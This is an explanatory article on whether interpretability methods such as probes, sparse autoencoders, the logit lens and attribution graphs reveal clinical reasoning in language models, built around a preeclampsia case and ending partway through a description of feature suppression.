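# Whether interpretability methods reveal the clinical reasoning behind language models' medical answers

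## What it would mean for a model to reason clinically

Large language models such as Claude and ChatGPT give fluent and often correct answers to medical questions, but the answers do not show how the models arrived at them. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers a model computes while answering and tries to work out what they represent. Since 2025, several research groups have used these methods to investigate whether a model that gives a sensible clinical answer used anything like clinical reasoning to reach it.

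In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, a short description of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They asked the model for the one other symptom worth asking about, and it answered "visual disturbances".

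A doctor would probably approve of the model's answer, because the findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, and disturbed vision is one of its warning signs. The word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt, however, and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether anything inside the model corresponded to that diagnosis. The model later named preeclampsia in a written rationale, but a rationale written after an answer is not necessarily an accurate account of what produced the answer.

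Doctors use the term differential diagnosis for both the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings and the process of narrowing that list. For this patient the list would include preeclampsia and disorders of the biliary system (the gallbladder and bile ducts), which can also cause pain under the right ribs, nausea and abnormal liver tests. The review *Transforming clinical reasoning* describes the narrowing as a cycle in which the clinician forms a hypothesis, orders or interprets a test, refines the hypothesis and repeats this until one explanation stands out. A follow-up question is the easiest test to do. Clinicians choose such tests partly by working forwards from a suspected cause to its expected effects. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* gives the example that if heart failure is making a patient breathless, the doctor should expect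 a raised level of BNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. In the same way, a doctor who suspects preeclampsia asks the pregnant woman about her eyesight because the disease can affect vision.

### Why a correct answer leaves the question open

A language model could take a shorter path. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, contrast two routes to "visual disturbances". On the shorter one, the model relies on the fact that words like those in the prompt tend to occur near "visual disturbances" in medical writing, without making a diagnosis. On the other, it goes from the symptoms to preeclampsia, and from preeclampsia to its further symptoms. For this patient, both routes end in the same words. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks more generally whether language models rely on memorisation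 and table look-up or on processing internal stand-ins for features of the world. He argues that they do at least some of the latter, which still leaves each particular case to be investigated.

More test questions are of limited help in showing whether a model reasons clinically. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient and looks up its score on a diagnostic benchmark. The model could score 95% while relying heavily on superficial cues. She could instead look for its record on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what she wanted the model to tell her. They also describe an experiment outside medicine in which researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The model sorted them reliably, but it relied on actors' names that happened to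 go with good or bad reviews in the data, and swapping one name for another often reversed its verdict. A clinical model could in principle rely on similar coincidences, and an ordinary accuracy score would not reveal this if the test cases contained the same coincidences.

A wrong answer also does not prove that the model lacked the relevant knowledge, because a sound computation may have run but been outweighed by a less reliable one. A model can also reason and recall at the same time. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues find one path that runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another that runs directly from Dallas to Austin. Finding out whether a model reasoned, recalled, or did both therefore requires examining its computation.

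### From a case description to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each one into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

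h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

where h(0) is the vector for the original token and the other terms are what the two parts of each layer have added. The attention part (Attn) carries information between positions, so that "30 weeks gestation", early in the prompt, can affect the position where the answer will begin. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token it could produce next. It selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

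Researchers call the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights, set during training, stay the same. Queloz and Beckmann compare a transformer to a jury that sits in relays, where each new panel reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own, with nobody presiding. The comparison illustrates that no part of a transformer is reserved in advance for the differential diagnosis. If some part does serve that function, it developed during training, and researchers have to find it among the activations.

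Researchers rarely find a concept such as preeclampsia in a single neuron, the smallest unit of the network. A neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common, so its activity is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to one recognisable concept. If preeclampsia corresponds to a direction, the feature is more active the further the residual stream extends along that direction.

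Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Under that definition, calling something a "preeclampsia feature" already implies that it affects the model's behaviour. A looser definition, in which a feature only has to respond to a concept, is safer for weighing medical evidence because it leaves that effect to be tested. Researchers also choose the names of features, which Lindsey and colleagues do after reading the texts on which each feature is most active. A named feature may not be the only place where the model represents the concept, since other structures with the same role may remain undiscovered.

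### Three claims, and what each would take to prove

The statement "the model had preeclampsia in mind" runs together claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is that the diagnosis is decodable, meaning that it can be read from the model's activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as the patient's disease, from the activations. If the probe predicts well for patients it has not seen, the activations contain the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. An older review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), found that researchers had drawn various conclusions from successful probes, including some about use, and that some were much better supported than others. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which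 carries information about the streets and also about the kind of ink available at the factory where it was printed. Someone finding her way across the city uses only the information about the streets. Similarly, a probe could recover a diagnosis that has no effect on the model's answer. For this reason, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) treat decodability and causal impact as separate requirements in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*.

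To show that a model uses a diagnosis to reach its answer, researchers have to alter the model's representation of that diagnosis and check that the answer changes in the way expected for that diagnosis. They can force the feature's activation down while the model runs (suppression) or add the direction that represents the disease (steering). A change in the answer isn't enough by itself, because a large enough push to the activations in almost any direction might disturb it. Yetman's map can similarly soak up spilled milk regardless of what is printed on it. A convincing experiment therefore compares the intervention with controls, such as an equally strong push in a random direction or towards an unrelated disease, and shows that only altering the diagnosis changes the answer as expected. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds a test for cases in which the internal representation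 is wrong. If shifting it towards the correct label improves the model's performance, that is evidence that the model had misrepresented the case and was relying on the mistake.

Interventions also have limits. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once, or work through a path the model would not normally take, so they accept it as evidence of influence but not as an explanation. If suppressing a diagnosis inside the model doesn't change its answer, the model may not have used the diagnosis, or other components may have compensated. Queloz and Beckmann describe an example in a version of GPT-2, where some components copy a name into the answer. When researchers suppress one of them, others in later layers compensate.

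The strongest claim is that the model weighs findings for and against different conditions, and that its answer depends on how those conditions compare. Suppressing the model's representation of preeclampsia cannot establish this, even if the model then stops asking about eyesight, because the same suppression would also break a memorised chain from high blood pressure in pregnancy to preeclampsia to visual disturbances. Researchers could test this claim better by adding and removing findings, changing which rival diagnoses are plausible, and checking whether the internal representations of preeclampsia and its rivals, and then the answer, change as the new evidence requires.

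### A standard for weighing evidence

A small calculation can make "as the new evidence requires" fairly exact. The numbers are illustrative, not clinical estimates. Suppose that, on the findings so far, the pregnant woman has preeclampsia with probability 0.70 and biliary disease with probability 0.30, and that no other diagnosis is being considered. Suppose also that disturbed vision occurs in 40% of patients with preeclampsia and 2% of patients with biliary disease.

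Asking the patient whether her vision is disturbed is useful because the answer changes the probability of preeclampsia. Of 1,000 such women, 700 would have preeclampsia and 300 would have biliary disease. Disturbed vision would affect 280 of those with preeclampsia and 6 of those with biliary disease. If the patient answers yes, she is one of those 286, and the probability of preeclampsia rises from 0.7 to 280/286, or about 0.98. If she answers no, she is one of the remaining 714, of whom 420 have preeclampsia, and the probability falls to about 0.59.

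What gives it this power is the ratio of 40% to 2%. Disturbed vision is twenty times as common in one disease as in the other. Doctors call such a figure a likelihood ratio, and Moosapour, Raza and colleagues (2011), in *Conceptualization of category-oriented likelihood ratio*, argue that students and novice physicians need to be aware of the diagnostic value of findings in order to decide well. How typical a symptom is of the leading diagnosis is a poor substitute. Take an invented symptom that 60% of preeclampsia patients have, along with 50% of biliary patients:

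| Question about | In preeclampsia | In biliary disease | Preeclampsia if yes | Preeclampsia if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed vision | 40% | 2% | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| The invented symptom | 60% | 50% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

If a model settled on preeclampsia and then named its most common symptom, it would ask about the invented symptom, and the answer would give it very little information. Comparing the two diagnoses would instead lead it to ask about vision. In the original case, both approaches may well lead to the same question, so a single textbook patient cannot show which one a model used.

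The starting probabilities also matter. If a model ignored them and treated the two diseases as equally likely, a "no" would lower the probability of preeclampsia to 0.38, making biliary disease the more likely diagnosis. The correct figure is 0.59, so preeclampsia is still more likely. Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, suggest that models may make this kind of error by matching symptoms to diseases without considering how common the diseases are. They offer this as a hypothesis, which they arrived at by prompting a language model for topics, so it should be treated only as something to test.

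Doctors seldom carry out this arithmetic, so it would be unfair to demand it of a model. *Transforming clinical reasoning* notes that diagnosis has a Bayesian form, in which probabilities change with evidence, but that clinicians typically work from rules of thumb or established schemas. They also recognise patterns. *Which Clinical Reasoning Models Are Used by Physiotherapists*, a scoping review of physiotherapists and other allied health professions, found pattern recognition in 19 studies, alongside hypothesis testing in 16 of them. A quick association inside a model therefore does not rule out clinical reasoning, just as it does not in an experienced doctor.

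The calculation gives the direction in which a sound judgement should move, and roughly how far. Evidence for gallstones should make the model less likely to answer preeclampsia. If the patient is not pregnant and has not recently given birth, the model should nearly rule preeclampsia out. The same should hold across many unfamiliar patients, since a model could have memorised the right response to any one of them.

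Lindsey and colleagues had trouble applying this standard to another patient, a 45-year-old man with fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model proposed asking about chest pain, an excellent way to distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Features for both conditions were active and made this answer more likely, although the man's symptoms contributed only weakly to the features for acute coronary syndrome. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

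## Reading medical concepts from a model's activations

To find out whether a model represents a diagnosis such as preeclampsia, researchers must relate the thousands of numbers in its activations to medical concepts. They mostly use four methods: linear probes, differences between average activations, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. Probes and average differences require labelled cases. Sparse autoencoders require only text, but someone has to name their features afterwards. The logit lens requires no labels or naming because it uses the model's own vocabulary.

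### Probes and average differences

To build a probe for preeclampsia, a researcher collects case descriptions, labels each one according to whether the patient has the disease, and runs them all through the model. At a chosen layer and token position, often the last token before the answer, she records the activation vector h. She then fits a classifier to the vectors and their labels, usually a logistic regression of the kind that *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) sets out:

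p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by a learned weight in w, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, but leaves the language model unchanged.

Researchers then test the probe on cases that were not used to train it. They commonly report AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. If one note about a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can score well by using details that identify the patient, so all material from one patient has to go in the same set.

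A simpler method skips the training and subtracts one average from another:

d = (mean of h over preeclampsia cases) − (mean of h over comparison cases)

This gives a direction d in the activations. The product d · h scores a new patient with activations h, and researchers can also use d to steer the model. The meaning of d depends on the comparison group. If the comparison cases are healthy pregnancies, d will include the model's representation of illness in general. Using pregnant women with high blood pressure from other causes should bring d closer to preeclampsia itself.

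Both methods can pick up something that merely accompanies the disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one value in the activations rises by 0.3 when the patient has preeclampsia, and another rises by 1 when the note uses abbreviations. If 80% of the preeclampsia notes and 10% of the comparison notes use abbreviations, the difference in means is (0.3, 0.7), which mostly reflects writing style. Along this direction, an abbreviated note about a woman without preeclampsia scores 0.7, while a note in full sentences about a woman with it scores only 0.09. The AUROC would still be 0.98, because abbreviations and preeclampsia usually occur together in these notes. A trained probe can learn to give style less weight, but only if its training cases include enough notes with either preeclampsia or abbreviations but not both.

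### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't start from a diagnosis. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, record the activations at one layer, and train a second, smaller network to rewrite each activation vector as a short list of active features. In the notation of O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, slightly simplified, the encoder and decoder are:

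f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns h into f, a list of feature strengths that is much longer than h itself. The function σ sets every strength below a threshold to zero, so most features are off for any given token. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding together the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

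‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity constraint. A larger λ makes the network use fewer features. Other versions penalise the total strength of the features or keep only a fixed number of the strongest.

A sparse autoencoder outputs numbered features without names, and choosing a name can be difficult when a feature concerns a diagnosis. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Those are competing diagnoses, so the choice of label could change what a researcher concludes about the model's differential diagnosis.

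Another problem is that an autoencoder may lack a feature for a disease that the model represents. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. They also cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data, from different random starting points, learn substantially different features.

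O'Neill and colleagues suspected that autoencoders miss so much because they are trained on general text. They trained theirs on activations from layer 20 of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with GemmaScope, a public set of general-purpose autoencoders for the same models. The medical autoencoders explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance in the activations. The models also predicted text better when the researchers replaced their activations with the medical autoencoders' reconstructions than with GemmaScope's.

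To test the features, a language model wrote a description of each, and the researchers checked how well that description predicted where the feature would be active. They report the result as an F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of actual activations that were predicted. Features for infectious mononucleosis and for the femur in orthopaedic injuries scored a perfect 1.00, and one for taste sensations scored 0.94. General-purpose features, such as those for "often" (0.98) and forms of the verb "get" (0.99), also scored highly, so a high score means that the description fits, whether or not the feature is medically relevant. One medical feature, which scored 0.97, is active on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, and seems to respond to the letters "lapse".

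Both example texts for the mononucleosis feature contain the word "mononucleosis", so the score shows that the feature responds when a text names the disease. A diagnostic feature would also have to respond to a description of a teenager with a sore throat, swollen glands and fatigue that doesn't name the disease. Most of the training text came from medical entrance exams, and the researchers tested the features on the same collection, so the scores may not carry over to hospital notes. The researchers also say that steering with these features gives more precise control over the model, but they present no steering experiment.

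When the researcher can name a diagnosis in advance, a probe has an advantage over an autoencoder because it is fitted directly to that label and can use the whole activation vector. A short list of autoencoder features can perform worse than the full representation. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) studied models that process medical images and found that ten features recovered at most 87.8% of the full representation's performance on later tasks. The autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, such as when a model has relied on something that no researcher thought to label.

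### The logit lens

At its last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, the unembedding W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to earlier layers:

token probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U h(ℓ))

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which gives a ranked list of words for each layer and position. Each list approximates what the model would output if its computation stopped at that layer. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) credits the method to a researcher writing as nostalgebraist in 2020.

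For the pregnant woman with pain under her ribs, a researcher could use the logit lens to check whether the probability of "preeclampsia" rises in the middle layers, even though the model then writes "visual disturbances". The method has found unstated steps outside medicine. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model answered questions that required an intermediate entity, and the logit lens gave that entity a high probability by layer 5.

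The logit lens is unreliable at early layers because training fits the unembedding only to the last layer. In a twelve-layer model, *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that the lens's top guess was the correct next token 3.9% of the time at the third layer, 10.8% at the seventh and 39.0% at the last. A tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, raised the third-layer figure to 10.7% and the seventh to 19.0%, so some information that seems absent from early layers is present in a form the logit lens cannot decode. A top-ranked word can also mislead, because later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10 (*PatchLens*, 2026). Long disease names are hard to identify because the lens reads one token at a time, and a name such as "preeclampsia" may begin with a fragment that also begins many unrelated words.

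### Where models process medical knowledge

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, asked which layers handle different kinds of medical knowledge. They studied Llama3.3-70B, Gemma3-27B, MedGemma-27B, Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, and combined four techniques:

- UMAP, which compresses activation vectors into a few dimensions while trying to keep similar ones close together. A silhouette score then measures how well the vectors group by category, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the groups overlap.
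- Weight saliency, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in each layer's weights.
- Layer lesioning, which removes one layer at a time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rated how much worse the answer had become.
- Activation patching, which copies one layer's output from one prompt into another. For example, the researchers ran one case that pointed to angina and another that pointed to pneumonia, and measured how far the copied output restored the first answer.

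The resulting map for Llama3.3-70B, which has 80 layers numbered from 0, looks like this:

| Knowledge | Layers | Example of a prompt used for UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 | "He is 20 years old." |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 | "A patient has headache." |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 | "A patient was diagnosed with COPD." |
| Drugs | 15–45 | "A patient takes Atorvastatin." |
| Drug doses | 0–40, inconclusive | (no usable UMAP measure) |

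Marinescu and colleagues conclude that Llama processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most of the analyses pointed to the second half, so the finding does not describe language models in general. Even for Llama, the conclusion depends on how one interprets the clustering. The map marks the layers where the silhouette score rises fastest, but the score peaks much later, at layer 58 for diseases, 63 for symptoms and 78 for drugs grouped by medical specialty.

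The groups are also poorly separated. The best silhouette score for diseases in any of the five models was 0.21, in Qwen-32B, and in Gemma3-27B and MedGemma-27B it never rose above zero. The maps are therefore too coarse to show whether a model distinguishes preeclampsia from biliary disease in a particular patient. The models may still distinguish the diseases, since a probe can find a boundary between groups that overlap in most respects. The disease prompts for UMAP also name the diagnosis, so that part of the analysis concerns how the model handles a diagnosis it has been given.

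Some representations had odd shapes. At one layer of Llama, patient ages formed a line with a break between 17 and 18, which the researchers interpreted as a boundary between teenagers and adults. Descriptions of Parkinson's disease and COPD (a chronic lung disease) formed a circular pattern, in which late stages often lay closer to "healthy with no symptoms" than earlier stages did. UMAP can distort long distances, and the prompts differed in wording as well as severity, so it is hard to tell how much of this pattern comes from the model. Drugs grouped more by medical specialty than by how they work, with best scores in Llama of 0.19 for specialty and 0.07 for mechanism. In Gemma3-27B and MedGemma-27B, the activations collapsed into a few clumps at intermediate layers and spread out again by the end.

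Marinescu and colleagues also prompted Llama with 50 different doses of potassium chloride, from the recommended amount to a lethal one. The activations formed two groups, but these did not match the model's predictions of whether the patient would live or die. The researchers say they do not understand why. A visible grouping can evidently reflect a distinction other than the one a researcher is looking for.

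### Looking for one diagnosis

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried to decode specific candidate diagnoses from a model's activations before it answers. More of the medical work looks for broader categories, such as a chapter of the disease classification or whether a case is an emergency. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found dedicated representations of clinical concepts in all eleven open models they tested, but these are not a list of competing diagnoses for one patient. Studies that track such a list tend to take it from the model's output. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) asks the model for up to five diagnoses with a confidence for each, and warns that these probabilities are not the model's internal belief. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) uses the model's next-word probabilities for ten labelled options.

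Kale and Bajwa (2026) come closer in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, although they study one diagnosis and models that read images as well as text. They asked the models whether chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. On 432 X-rays labelled as showing one, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" every time, often with a fluent description of healthy lungs. MedGemma-4B detected 38% of these cases, and Lingshu-7B detected 67%.

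Kale and Bajwa then trained a probe on the last layer of each model, at the position where the answer begins. The AUROC was 0.545 for Qwen and 0.613 for HuatuoGPT, compared with 0.786 for Lingshu, which is built on the same base model as both. Qwen reached 0.634 at its best layer, but this fell to 0.578 when they chose the layer without looking at the test cases.

Many patients in this collection already had a chest drain, a tube inserted to treat a collapsed lung. When the researchers excluded positive cases with a visible drain, Lingshu's AUROC fell from 0.786 to 0.598, and the figures for Qwen and HuatuoGPT dropped below 0.5. These numbers are rough because only 92 positive cases remained and the drain labels came from a model, but they suggest that the probe was partly detecting the drain.

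The figures were higher for a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung: 0.716 for Qwen, 0.746 for HuatuoGPT and 0.851 for Lingshu. Kale and Bajwa treat this as the decisive test. The outlines confirm that the disease was present, but drains may not have been equally common in patients with and without it.

On these results, the diagnosis can probably be decoded from models that never report it. Kale and Bajwa go further and describe it as "suppressed at the output". The results would fit equally well if the failing models had a weaker signal that could not overcome a strong tendency to answer "no". Kale and Bajwa did not alter the signal to test which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that their probe does not show whether the models use the information.

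### What a good probe score leaves open

A probe can also compute a diagnosis that the model has not made. Suppose the activations record that the patient is pregnant, that her blood pressure is high and that her liver enzymes are raised, but the model has never combined these findings into "preeclampsia". A probe trained on labelled patients could learn to add up the findings, giving each a positive weight. This is a reasonable diagnostic rule, so the probe would predict preeclampsia accurately.

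Researchers keep probes simple partly for this reason. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about computer code, notes that a more powerful classifier could combine pieces of information through extra computation, making an answer seem available in the model earlier than it is. In medicine, however, even a linear probe can add up symptoms. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of classifier on the findings in the prompt, without the language model. If it predicts the disease as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model inferred anything beyond those findings.

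Control tasks address another worry, that the probe has enough capacity to memorise its training cases. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes of increasing size to predict a model's final answer before it began writing out its reasoning. Accuracy on the training cases rose from 30.0% to 95.9% as the probes grew. Accuracy on new cases stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, close to the 17.6% expected from guessing, so the larger probes had only memorised more of the training cases.

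In a common version of the control, researchers shuffle the labels among the cases and retrain the probe. If the probe still beats chance, it must be using something other than the link between activations and labels. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, a probe for the next multiple-choice option reached 42.6% after shuffling, where chance was 33.3%. Models tend to discuss the options in order, which made some labels more likely than others, and the researchers drew no conclusion from that experiment.

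Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the reliance on chest drains, because it breaks the label's link to the drain as well as to the disease. A probe that relies entirely on drains would therefore fall to chance and pass the test. To catch a correlate, researchers have to find cases in which only the correlate or only the disease is present.

A probe can also detect what a model is about to write rather than what it will conclude. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activations just before its written reasoning first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to be named in 96.6% of cases, against 23.4% by chance. A second probe, trained at the same positions to predict the final answer, was right in 22.1% of cases, close to its chance level of 18.6%. Similarly, if a model is writing out a differential diagnosis,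 a probe for gallstones may respond because "gallstones" is the next word, whatever the model goes on to conclude. But with a different model, a different type of probe and general exam questions, Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to read from the activations than the next option.

A probe that passes all these checks shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, probes predicted a model's final answer before the model wrote any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most of the non-medical tasks tested. The researchers then shifted the activations along the probe's direction and reversed more than half of the answers, which is much better evidence than the AUROC that the model uses the information.

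The same step failed in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which examined medical questions that a model could answer correctly on repeated sampling but got wrong when it reasoned at length. A probe identified this pattern with a balanced accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tried 29 ways of steering with fixed directions, and none corrected the answers. They suspect the direction overlaps with others that the model needs, so the failure does not prove that the model ignores the information.

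## Tracing and suppressing a diagnosis: the preeclampsia case

Attribution graphs are an attempt to find out which details of a case lead a model to represent a diagnosis, and what the model does with that information next. A probe may find preeclampsia in the model's activations, but it shows neither. Each graph maps which features raised or lowered which others on the way to one output token, so a researcher can look for a path from "30 weeks gestation", through a possible diagnosis, to the first word of the answer.

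Lindsey and colleagues published attribution graphs for four medical prompts in March 2025. They studied the case of the pregnant woman with high blood pressure most closely, and it is the only one in which they describe suppressing a diagnosis. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by largely the same team, explains the method and its weaknesses. The method simplifies the model at several points, and most of these simplifications affect how much the preeclampsia result can prove.

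### How researchers build an attribution graph

The researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a transcoder, to produce the same outputs using features instead of neurons. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations it receives, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

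If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations at that layer are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU keeps any value above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds together the contributions of features at that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training reduces the gap between these estimates and the true outputs, while a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features missed a substantial part of what the MLPs computed. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a smaller, 18-layer research model on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. When they replaced its MLPs with their best transcoder, the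 model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the prompts.

To close this gap, the researchers build a separate version of the substitute for each prompt, called a local replacement model. At every layer and token position, they add a correction equal to the transcoder's error. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on earlier ones, at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. They fix the factors that rescale the residual stream as well. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

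Once attention and rescaling are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple multiplication. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes between the two. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the target is active if that sum exceeds its threshold. Here is how this might work for a preeclampsia feature, with invented numbers:

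| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| High blood pressure | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Headache | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.9 |

If the threshold is 2.5, the preeclampsia feature is active. Without the pregnancy edge, the total would be 1.9 and the feature would be off. Researchers can test this kind of prediction in the original model.

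### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers remove the parts that have little influence on the answer. To measure influence, they ignore the sign of each edge and rescale the edges so that the inputs to every node add up to 1. In the example, pregnancy supplies 2.0 of the 3.9 units of input to the preeclampsia feature, or about 51%. If the preeclampsia feature in turn supplied 40% of the input to the answer, the path from pregnancy through preeclampsia to the answer would have a strength of 0.51 × 0.40, or about 0.2. The total influence of one node on another is the sum over all such paths, of every length:

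B = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A is the table of rescaled edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They acknowledge that the cut-offs are arbitrary and were chosen to make the graphs readable.

A pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt about an organisation's acronym, for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, so the three features go into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic grouping methods, but none met all their needs.

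In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features based on their descriptions. For 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas and Austin one, the groups included one for the unstated intermediate step. Diagnoses may be harder to group than US states, because the features for a disease overlap with those for its symptoms. Researchers usually suppress a whole group at once, so the grouping also affects what an experiment tests.

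### The path through preeclampsia

For the pregnant woman, Claude 3.5 Haiku's two most likely completions were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia. The second fits the prompt less well, because the prompt asks what the patient is experiencing, and a laboratory usually detects protein in the urine before a patient would notice anything. This slightly suggests that the model was listing signs of the disease mostly without accounting for which ones a patient could report.

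Lindsey and colleagues found several kinds of active features connected with preeclampsia. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, others to discussions of its symptoms, and others to almost any text about the condition. Since the prompt never names the disease, the description of the patient must have activated the features that usually respond to its name. This evidence goes further than that for the mononucleosis feature in O'Neill and colleagues' medical autoencoder, whose example texts both named the disease.

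The pregnancy features were the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by those for high blood pressure. Upper abdominal pain, headache and abnormal liver tests contributed less. This makes clinical sense, since the pain and liver results would also fit biliary disease. But the size of an edge depends partly on how active the source feature is, so it isn't a likelihood ratio.

Features for biliary disorders, such as cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and cholestasis (reduced flow of bile), were active at the same time. The preeclampsia features activated features for visual problems and proteinuria, which correspond to the two most likely answers. The graph therefore contains the longer of Queloz and Beckmann's two routes, the one that passes through a diagnosis.

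The published diagram simplifies this graph. Lindsey and colleagues note that many other medical features were active, including some with little obvious relevance to the diagnosis. They say the path through preeclampsia appears to be the critical one for the answer.

### What happened when they suppressed preeclampsia

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so its claims about Claude itself are hypotheses. Researchers test them by changing features while the original model runs. Suppression takes four steps:

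1. Choose a group of features and record how active each one is on the prompt.
2. Give each feature a new, lower value, usually a negative multiple of its original activation.
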